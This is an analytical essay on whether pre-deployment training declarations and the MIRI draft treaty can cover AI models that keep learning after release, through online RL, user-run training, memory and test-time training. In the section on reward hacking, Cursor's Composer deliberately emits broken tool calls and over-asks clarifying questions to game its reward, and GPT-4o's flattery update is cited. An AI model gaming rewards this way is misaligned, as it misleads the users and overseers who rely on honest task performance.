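# Learning during deployment and what pre-deployment training declarations can cover

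## Training declarations and the assumption that learning ends at release

A training declaration is a developer's statement to a regulator or treaty body about how it trained an AI model or plans to train one, covering the methods, data, amount of computation and purpose. Regulators would want such statements because it is hard for outsiders to tell how a finished model works. Some proposals would restrict developers to tools, meaning AI systems that do a bounded task when asked and do not pursue goals of their own over time. Under such a rule, the declaration would be the main evidence that a product is a tool.

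A training declaration describes an AI system as it was on the day of filing, but the system can keep learning after release. Providers retrain systems on feedback from live users, some methods change a model while it is running, and some systems save notes and reuse them later. A system that learned enough in these ways could become so different that its declaration would be out of date, even if it was true when filed.

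### How developers build and run a model

A modern language model calculates its output using billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. If w stands for the weights and L(w) for the error, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to each weight and η is a small step size. Developers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

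In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Everything after that is post-training. Developers may fine-tune the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, or they may use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Agentic RL applies this to tasks of many steps. The model runs commands, reads the results and tries again, and the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

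When the developers are satisfied with the model, they save a checkpoint, a copy of its weights at that point, and deploy it. Running the model on a user's input is called inference, and ordinary inference does not change the weights. The model responds to the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can process at once, but that text does not carry over to the next session.

### Tools, agents and the four parts of agency

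A code-completion tool in a programmer's editor reads the lines around the cursor and proposes the next few, which the programmer can accept or ignore. A coding agent told to fix a bug would open files, run tests and keep going until the bug was gone. The same model could underlie both, and they may differ only in the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control loops.

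Treating agency as a matter of degree is more useful here than defining "agent". In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues define an agent as any AI system that enables interaction with a virtual environment, which might already include a completion tool with permission to open files. Agency can instead be split into four measurable parts: how long a task the system completes unaided, how many kinds of action it can take, whether it keeps goals from one session to the next, and how much it does without being asked.

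The best-developed measure of task length is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR first times people on a set of tasks and runs the model about eight times on each. It then fits the curve P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b ln t)), which predicts the model's chance of success, P, from the logarithm of the human time, t. The fit determines a and b. P equals one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

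That person has little prior context, as a new hire would, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These fields suit a coding product. The scale has a ceiling. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated suite held relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. A completion tool starts near the bottom of the scale, which leaves plenty of room to measure gains.

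The range of actions is easier to list than to score. It consists of the system's tools, permissions and connections, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call affordances, and a provider can add to them by changing a configuration file, without any training. To test whether a system keeps goals across sessions, an evaluator can start a task, open a new session the next day and see whether the system resumes the task without a reminder. Initiative is the share of actions that the system takes without a user request. The completion tool scores low on all these measures, though slightly above zero on initiative because it offers suggestions whenever the programmer pauses.

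### What a tools-only declaration would contain

Under a tools-only rule, the developer of the completion tool might declare that it pre-trained the model on public code with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, fine-tuned it on pairs of unfinished and finished functions, used no agentic RL, and intends it to propose the next few lines. Inspectors would then compare the declaration with the training code, the data and the records of computer use.

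The phrase they would care about most is "no agentic RL". Pre-training on text exposes a model to descriptions of long projects, but agentic RL gives it rewarded practice at carrying them out, including noticing mistakes and recovering from them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds the greatest recent progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, and says improvement comes increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This fits the suspicion that autonomy comes from the later stages of training, although the finding does not separate agentic RL from the rest of post-training, which covers much more. Agentic RL also leaves evidence for an inspector to find, because it needs simulated environments to act in, code that computes the reward, and large numbers of many-step transcripts.

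### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training computation to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP would have to be reported, approved and monitored, while runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

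The limits are deliberately low. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab, and any larger cluster would have to move into a monitored facility. There is a separate limit on post-training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights that nobody can withdraw. That limit is meant to at least prevent large modifications to these models.

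The report is effectively a training declaration. Before a run starts, the coalition's technical body must receive all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can then ask for checkpoints and order a pause. This procedure is stricter than an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which counted thirty days of silence from the agency as approval.

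The draft limits scale, regardless of whether a model is a tool. It would permit a small agent but forbid a very large completion model, unless the coalition granted an exemption. The coalition could use its list of approved techniques to impose a tools-only rule. If it left agentic RL off the list, any run above 10^22 FLOP that used agentic RL would be a violation.

### The assumption that training fixes ability

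Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they use computation as an available proxy. The proxy works only if training determines most of what a model can do. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that much of present AI governance makes this assumption, treating a model's capabilities as primarily a function of the computation and data used to train it. For years this was a good approximation. Researchers found that performance improved predictably as developers scaled up pre-training.

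The assumption that learning ends at release comes with a second one, that nothing important changes afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues state this formally. Let z be the internal state of a system after some number of turns and sessions, including its weights, its stored notes and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z keeps its release value, so the same question yields the same distribution for every user on every day. A declaration filed once, before release, describes that initial z.

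Even when a model is frozen, outsiders have trouble confirming that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed public documentation from 13 providers and found that no provider's documents fully connected the model in the published safety evaluation to the one customers were using.

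Goemans and colleagues mainly criticize the first assumption. They use "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training, and they sort present gains into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs. In one of their examples, a technique that combines many attempts at a problem made a model with about four billion weights perform as well as much larger reasoning models. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer never had for testing, such as classified data.

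Systems gain is the difficult case for a tools-only rule. Someone could wrap the completion model in a loop that lets it run tests and try again, without changing its declared weights. That loop imitates at inference some of what agentic RL would have taught the model. A training record can still capture some systems gains, because Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow use as one, and fine-tuning changes weights.

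Their account leaves open how much of recent progress comes from outside the model. They offer cases but no overall estimate, and one of their recommendations is to measure these gains better. They also address the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do, since most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities even if the ceiling stays where it is. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that some parts of a declaration are more informative than others. A small figure for training computation is still evidence of how far a scaffold could take the model. A declaration of "no agentic RL" is weaker evidence, because a strong base model with a good scaffold may not need it.

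Scher and colleagues concede part of this, writing that innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement. They would restrict research on such methods partly for that reason.

Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge or skills after its initial training, as a future limit rather than a present one. Continual learning usually requires changing the model's weights, and networks that learn new tasks tend to lose old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Current language models stay mostly static for this reason. If this problem is solved, a model that was safe at release could become less safe, either because users deliberately fed it bad data or because it accidentally lost its safety training. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring after release might help, but that much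 depends on the form continual learning takes. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### Three ways a declared tool could go on learning

The completion tool could learn after release through online RL, changes to its weights during use, or memory. The MIRI definitions treat these differently. They define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their examples include fine-tuning and RL, and the wording does not limit training runs to the period before release. Laws already in force have their own definitions.

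In online RL, the provider records which suggestions programmers accept and reject, turns that record into a reward, retrains the model and releases a new checkpoint, as the developer of the code editor Cursor has done. This is clearly a training run under the draft, but it fits the reporting duty badly because the report must include all the training data before the run begins, and the data from future use does not exist yet. The technical body may approve a set of small modifications to the training procedure in advance, but that provision does not cover data that is still unknown.

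Small updates can also add up to a total above the treaty's limits. Suppose each daily update takes 10^21 FLOP, about seventeen and a half hours on sixteen H100s at the drafters' rate. Each update is a tenth of the size that triggers monitoring, but the total passes that threshold after ten days and passes 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training, after a hundred. Articles II and IV, which hold the definitions and the training limits, contain no rule for adding up successive runs. The provider therefore breaks the treaty in the fourth month if the whole stream counts as one computational process, but may continue for years without filing a report if each update counts as its own run.

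When a model's weights change during use, the copy that serves one programmer adjusts some of its weights as it reads that programmer's project, so two customers soon have slightly different models. The definition also covers these changes, since it includes gradient-based methods and "other search/learning methods". But each adjustment is far smaller than a daily retraining and happens during inference. The draft relies on distinguishing training from inference, partly by restricting the bandwidth between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference does. A small update on the same chips that answer the user might not need that extra bandwidth.

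Memory does not change a model's weights. The tool writes notes to a file, such as where a project keeps its tests or which fix failed last time, and the scaffold puts them back into the context window at the next session. Scher and colleagues exclude methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model", with prompting as their example, and a note placed in the context window is a kind of prompt. So the treaty does not require a report, however much the notes contain. Yet memory affects one of the four parts of agency, keeping goals across sessions. If a completion tool's notes include an unfinished plan to rewrite a module, and its scaffold lets it resume that plan the next morning, the tool has moved some way towards being an agent, even though its declaration is still entirely true.

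## Reinforcement learning from live user interactions

Cursor has the best-documented online RL loop. Its code editor runs two of the company's own models. Tab proposes the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that, given an instruction, reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. Tab resembles the completion tool in the imaginary declaration above, and Composer is the sort of system a tools-only rule would forbid. Cursor trains both by the same method on interactions with their users, so comparing them helps show which part of the method affects agency.

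The Cursor editor is now called Grok Build and keeps its agent software, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. In July, Moon (2026) reported on the first model that Elon Musk's AI company trained with Cursor, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor published its accounts of the loop between September 2025 and May 2026, before the renaming.

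### One turn of the loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle Cursor ran for Composer in March 2026. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond. A data pipeline condenses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from these interactions into rewards. A training step then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the adjusted model through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Users' interactions with the new checkpoint then provide the data for the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

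The tests in this cycle check for regressions. They would catch a checkpoint that writes worse code, but the published description includes no step to check whether a checkpoint is more autonomous than the last.

The mathematics of the training step is fairly short. Treat the model as a policy π_w(a | s), the probability that a model with weights w takes action a in situation s. For Tab, s is the state of the user's code and a is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. Let r(s, a) be the reward and J(w) the average reward that the model earns. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of J:

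∇J(w) = E[ r(s, a) · ∇ log π_w(a | s) ]

E averages over the situations users bring and the actions the model takes in them. The term ∇ log π_w(a | s) is the direction to move the weights so that action a becomes more likely in situation s. A positive reward moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further. Each update replaces w with w + η∇J(w).

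The policy gradient theorem is useful here because nobody can differentiate a programmer's reaction. For a single situation, the expected reward J(w) is the sum over actions of π_w(a | s) · r(s, a), and only the first factor depends on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is the average, over actions the model takes, of the reward times the gradient of the action's log probability. Cursor can estimate that average by showing suggestions and recording how programmers respond.

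The formula also explains why training needs fresh data, because the π_w inside the average has to be the policy being updated. After one update, the logs describe the previous policy. Suppose the old checkpoint almost never offered to rename a variable throughout a file and the new one often does. The old logs contain few reactions to that offer, so they give little evidence of whether users want it. Old records can be reweighted by the ratio of new to old probabilities, but the ratio becomes enormous for actions the old model rarely took. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They therefore collect fresh, "on-policy" data from each new checkpoint. Getting that data requires putting the checkpoint in front of users, which makes deployment a step in the training algorithm.

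### Tab and the value of silence

Tab, Cursor's code-suggestion model, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. It was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Wrong suggestions distract the programmer, and in many situations even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next. GitHub's Copilot had handled this with a separate filter, which, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, used eleven features of the situation and suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

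Their example assigns a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so training makes the model likelier to show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, and training suppresses it. Nobody has to tell the model what p is. More generally, a reward of A for acceptance and −B for rejection sets the threshold at B/(A + B), so two numbers chosen by the company determine how forward the product is. The real reward is more complicated. It allows for the length of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

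Each step took 1.5 to 2 hours, including rollout and data collection. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and most of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. The reward is also based on acceptance, so these figures show that training improved what it optimized for, not necessarily that programmers got more done.

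This case is reassuring for a tools-only rule. Tab was trained on hundreds of millions of daily interactions, and it took less initiative afterward, interrupting people less often. The figures don't measure any other part of agency.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a reproduction of Cursor's method on an open model with 1.5 billion weights. RLinf modified an open-source editor plugin to report whether the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. Unlike Cursor, it lacked enough real users, so another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The small model's average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model from the same family about twenty times its size. The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of that gain may come from fitting the judge's scoring rather than from writing better completions.

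### Learning from the code users keep

A provider can also learn from users without RL. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the completion model in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. When the assistant receives a request, Echo marks the code just before and just after the cursor and tracks the gap between the two. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats the text now in the gap as the correct completion. A larger language model trims that text to the single logical unit the programmer needed at the time, and a filter removes broken code, passwords and the like.

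The training is supervised fine-tuning. It minimises −Σ log P_w(c_t | code before, code after), where the c_t are the tokens of the code that the programmer kept. The update is the same as a policy-gradient update in which the programmer's text replaces the model's action and the reward is fixed at 1. With this replacement, the data need not be used quickly, because the code a programmer settled on is a usable answer whichever checkpoint was running that day. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 samples. An inspector could read such a dataset before training starts, but Cursor's loop has no such dataset in advance.

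Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.55% for the Echo model and 25.01% for a version trained on static data. The team was improving the pipeline stage by stage during those five months, so the rise reflects those improvements more than learning from use alone. Echo's training data also includes empty answers, which teach the model when to suggest nothing. At 50,000 samples, one empty answer for every ten real ones worked best, and a larger share made the model too reluctant to suggest anything.

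The imaginary developer declared fine-tuning "on pairs of unfinished and finished functions" and no agentic RL. Echo's data consists of almost exactly such pairs, so the developer could keep changing the model by training on users' corrections every month, and the declaration would remain literally true. That may not matter much for single completions, but Dong and colleagues name agents that use tools over many steps as the most immediate next target. The "finished" half of each pair would then be a whole verified sequence of actions.

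### Composer

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 went through continued pre-training to improve its knowledge before release, and then large-scale RL in simulated coding environments, where an attempt can take 50 turns before it earns a reward. Simulation works well for code because a developer can copy a computer almost perfectly. The person who supervises the agent is much harder to simulate, so Cursor added RL from live user interactions.

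Cursor tested the live loop on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements to an existing agent. Cursor did not report base rates or the length of the test, and none of the three figures measures how long a task Composer can finish unaided or how often it acts without being asked.

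Reinforcement learning from live users may have only modest effects. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, calls it inefficient because expensive chips sit idle while users generate data. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the infrastructure, adds that a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulator, allowing the attempts to be compared, but gets only one attempt with a live user. Failed attempts in production also annoy customers, while those in simulation only use computer time. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use before release. Cassano points out that the model has to be good already, since people who dislike it will stop using it and producing feedback.

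The best argument that declarations can cope with online RL is that live users may only be able to refine an agent that already exists. If so, the training that made it an agent happened before release, and a regulator can ask about it. The argument is strong against the possibility that a provider releases a completion tool and lets users train it directly into a competent agent. It is weaker against gradual change, in which a good completion tool first learns to make slightly longer edits, then to link several of them, and is useful enough at every stage to keep its users. Cursor's experience does not settle whether this gradual change can happen, because Composer started out as an agent.

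### Reward hacking with real users

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Cursor found two examples in Composer's live training, and both follow from the formula.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer acts by calling tools, such as a command to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a good result gets a reward of +1, a bad one gets −1, and the model would complete a given task 20% of the time. A real attempt then gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Composer came to emit them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed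 this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a response with no edit carried no risk of a penalty. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some questions are welcome, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if nothing had changed. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

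Giving zero reward for doing nothing was central to Tab's design, but something very similar became a loophole in Composer. Cursor's fix also shows how directly the reward controls agency. It made Composer act more often without asking before risky edits, which left fewer decisions to humans. Cursor had good commercial reasons for the change, and users presumably preferred the result, but a declaration listing "online RL on user interactions" would have read the same before and after it.

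Daily Dose of DS (2026) treats both hacks as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a bigger risk of hacking, since the model can exploit any point where parts of the production system connect, but they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulator just raises the model's score, whereas real users want their work done, so every hack in effect becomes a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it "by definition, leads to a better model".

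The argument depends on that condition. It is unclear whether real users exposed the second hack, since Cursor credits its own monitoring of the editing rate. Users can also reward failure. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested this more systematically by simulating 127 "lives" of up to a year for small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each model worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most versions of the judge relied on the simulated user's reaction or on the model's own assessment.

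On a customer-service benchmark, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. One judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. On a shopping benchmark, where the user did know the outcome, an earlier judge misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of five models collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81).

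A better judging method, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged themselves. The experiment used small models and simulated users, whereas Cursor has far more data and tests every checkpoint before release. The result is most relevant to tasks whose outcome the user cannot easily check. A programmer can read a three-line suggestion from Tab before accepting it, but few will read everything an agent has done in an afternoon.

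### When the reward scores hours of work

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours, and they are adapting the loop to that. They say feedback will be less frequent but "crisper" because the user will judge a complete outcome.

Very little in the mathematics has to change. Write τ for a whole sequence of situations and actions, s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2 and so on to the end of the task, and R(τ) for a single reward given at the end. The policy gradient becomes

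∇J(w) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | s_t) ]

Tab is the special case with one action. With many actions, the final reward multiplies every term in the sum, so a good outcome makes every step that led to it more likely, including steps no user would have praised.

For example, a model trained with Tab's rewards might have two ways to fix a bug. If it proposes a fix immediately, the user accepts 60% of the time, which earns 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35 on average. If it first reads the related files and runs the tests, the user accepts 90% of the time, which earns 0.65. When the reward scores one action at a time, opening a file earns 0 and an immediate fix earns 0.35, so training favours the immediate fix. When the reward scores the outcome, the slower route earns more, so training reinforces reading, testing and carrying on. On tasks with a hundred times as many steps, the same kind of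 training favours recovering from errors, keeping track of a plan and not stopping to ask. These habits let a system complete long tasks unaided, which is the first of the four parts of agency.

This is agentic RL, which the tools-only declaration ruled out. A provider could breach the declaration by changing how it calculates the reward, while keeping the same users, model and training algorithm. An inspector could see this change only if the declaration stated what each reward measures and over how long a stretch of work.

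Whether it would work well is less certain. A single reward for hundreds of actions gives very little information about which of them mattered, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a call to a tool that does not exist, which barely changes the final reward when the other hundreds of calls are valid. To fix this, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produced with it. In the interview, Cassano describes another technique, in which Composer learns during RL to summarise its own work and restart from the summary. This lets a model that can read 200,000 tokens at once continue for millions.

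Cursor developed both methods in training before release. Composer 2.5 is better than its predecessor at sustained work on long tasks, which the company attributes to harder simulated environments, larger-scale training and new learning methods. So the evidence that longer rewards produce more autonomous models comes from simulation, and the live version is still only planned.

Longer tasks also slow the loop down. Cursor has been trying to shorten the time between checkpoints, but Cassano expects that it will eventually have to lengthen it as the model's tasks grow. Training needs fresh data, and a checkpoint that starts an eight-hour job cannot collect the reward for it in five hours. A regulator would then have somewhat more time between versions, at a point when the versions were more worth examining.

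Cursor's hope for clearer feedback also conflicts with Kongsilp's results. A user who returns to a finished task can say whether it looks right, and software tests may confirm it. But hours of unattended work contain many choices that no test covers, and a satisfied user may never learn of them. The reward would then reinforce those choices along with the rest of the work.

### Training run by the user

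A provider runs each of these loops, so a regulator can direct questions to it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that users can run themselves. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people install on their own computers. A server that the user controls holds the model, answers the agent's requests and trains the model on the conversations without interrupting the service.

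The reward comes from whatever happens next. If the user repeats a request, the last answer was probably poor, and if a test passes, it was probably good. A second model reads each action together with its sequel and votes several times, and the majority sets the reward r at −1, 0 or +1. When the sequel contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model also condenses it into a hint. The policy model then scores its original response again with the hint in its prompt. Each token of the response receives the value

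A_t = r + log π(a_t | s + hint) − log π(a_t | s)

so words that look worse in light of the hint become less likely and words that look better become more so. The training also limits how far one update can go. Once the probability of an action has risen by 28%, or fallen by 20%, relative to the model that produced the data, moving it further earns nothing. This keeps the new model close enough to the old one for the data to remain informative.

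Much of the improvement comes from the hints. The project page, also titled *OpenClaw-RL*, compares the methods after 16 updates. Reward votes alone scored 0.23, hints alone 0.72, and the two together 0.81. One person's conversations contain far less data than the billions of tokens Cursor can average over to find a weak signal, so the model has to learn more from each correction.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with a four-billion-weight model on three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the model as adapted once its first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions. When all three users shared one model, adaptation took 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store memories without changing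 the weights. When each user had a separate model, which is the more natural arrangement for a personal agent, retraining the weights had almost no speed advantage, taking 15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both memory systems. However, Wang and colleagues point out that stored memories take up space in the context window in every later session.

These preferences concern style, and learning to write warmer comments does not make a model more of an agent. However, Wang and colleagues also used the same framework to train agents that operate a command line, a graphical interface, a code repository and other tools in parallel simulated environments. In two of these settings, they compared a reward for the outcome alone with one that added a score for each step. The step scores raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool use and from 0.31 to 0.33 on the graphical interface. This method partly addresses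 the credit assignment problem, and the framework is publicly available.

The original developer of an open model could file an accurate declaration without knowing that users were still training the model. The default settings for personal agents start a training step after every 16 samples, the data stays on the user's machines by design, and the computation for a model this small is far below what the MIRI draft would require anyone to report. Each user would be training a different model, probably without ever having thought of themselves as an AI developer.

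## Continual learning and test-time training

OpenClaw-RL still trains the model in a separate process. Other methods merge use and training, so that a running copy changes its own weights as it reads, with no central loop pooling data from other users. This is test-time training, which *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) defines as any training that sets up its learning problem from the individual input. The paper contrasts this with the usual kind of continual learning, in which a provider might retrain a chatbot every hour on the latest news, but all users would have the same model at any given moment. With test-time training, users who feed in different text have different models.

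### One learning step

The basic update is the one developers use in pre-training, applied to text that arrives after release. Let W stand for the weights that may change and x_t for the t-th token of the input. Just before x_t arrives, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss ℓ_t is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so a surprising token produces a large loss. Each new token then triggers one step:

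W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Nobody has to label anything, because the next token of the user's own text is the correct answer.

Suppose the imaginary completion tool has only one weight, w, and a programmer's project names its functions fetch_user, fetch_order and so on, where other projects would write get_user. The tool assigns probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w) to "fetch" and 1 − p to "get". At release w = 0, so p is 50%. When "fetch" appears, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 and its slope is p − 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 1, w becomes 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, which raises p to 62% and cuts the loss to 0.47. A second "fetch" raises w to 0.88 and p to 71%, and a third raises w to 1.17 and p to 76%.

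A frozen model could also have picked up the habit from the code in its context window, but it would lose it when the window was cleared. Here the preference remains after the programmer closes the file, because it is stored in w.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The same copy then moves to a second project, which uses "get". The slope of the loss is now p, so three function names lower w to 0.41, then −0.19, then −0.64. Back in the first project, the tool gives "fetch" a probability of only 34%, which is worse than on the day of release. It lost what it had learned because both projects used the same weight. A real model has billions of weights, but its skills overlap in them, so an update that helps with today's input can damage an ability that the input does not use. Goemans and colleagues worry that a model could accidentally lose its safety training, which would be an example of the same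 effect.

Pre-training mostly avoids forgetting by mixing its examples so that every kind keeps coming back, but a deployed copy sees one user's work in the order it arrives. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the forgetting to momentum, the running average of recent gradients that most training algorithms use to update the weights. At the common setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average, so the latest 43 steps account for 99% of it. After a few hundred steps on a new task, the average contains almost no information about the directions that mattered for older tasks, and nothing stops the updates from undoing what the model learned from them.

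Developers also have a more practical reason to leave a released model unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. The benchmark report, red-team review, integration tests and any outside sign-off apply only to the exact file that was tested. The paper proposes a method that lets a model update its weights without changing the shipped file. This would help operators more than inspectors, because the shipped file would still match the declared one even if the running model had since learned a good deal.

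### Learning for the length of one document

Tandon and colleagues wanted to process long texts with less computation. Most language models are Transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention layers let each token draw on earlier tokens in the context window. MLPs process each token separately and hold much of the knowledge from pre-training. Full attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. Their method limits attention to roughly the latest 8,000 tokens and compresses everything older into the weights.

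After every thousand tokens or so, the model takes one gradient step on its prediction errors for those tokens. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed to preserve pre-trained knowledge. In a version with 760 million weights, 88 million of them change, about 12% of the model. The model also learns from its own output, taking a step after each thousand tokens it generates.

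Gradient steps do little for a model whose developers never prepared it for them. In a small experiment without attention, unprepared updating only slightly beat a model with no memory at all. Tandon and colleagues therefore rehearse deployment during pre-training. For each training document, the procedure starts from the initial weights W_0, takes the test-time steps through the document and averages the losses along the way:

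L(W_0) = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

It then adjusts W_0 to lower that average, an approach called meta-learning. Each W_{t−1} came from earlier gradient steps, so the calculation needs gradients of gradients. In the same small experiment, a model prepared this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

This partly helps inspectors, because the rehearsal happens before release and its code is distinctive, but it may become less visible. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets one part of the existing MLP blocks change during use, which avoids retraining from scratch. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), methods of this kind have shown gains after tens of billions of training tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with three billion weights on thirty billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^20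 FLOP, around a twentieth of the amount that would trigger a report under the MIRI draft.

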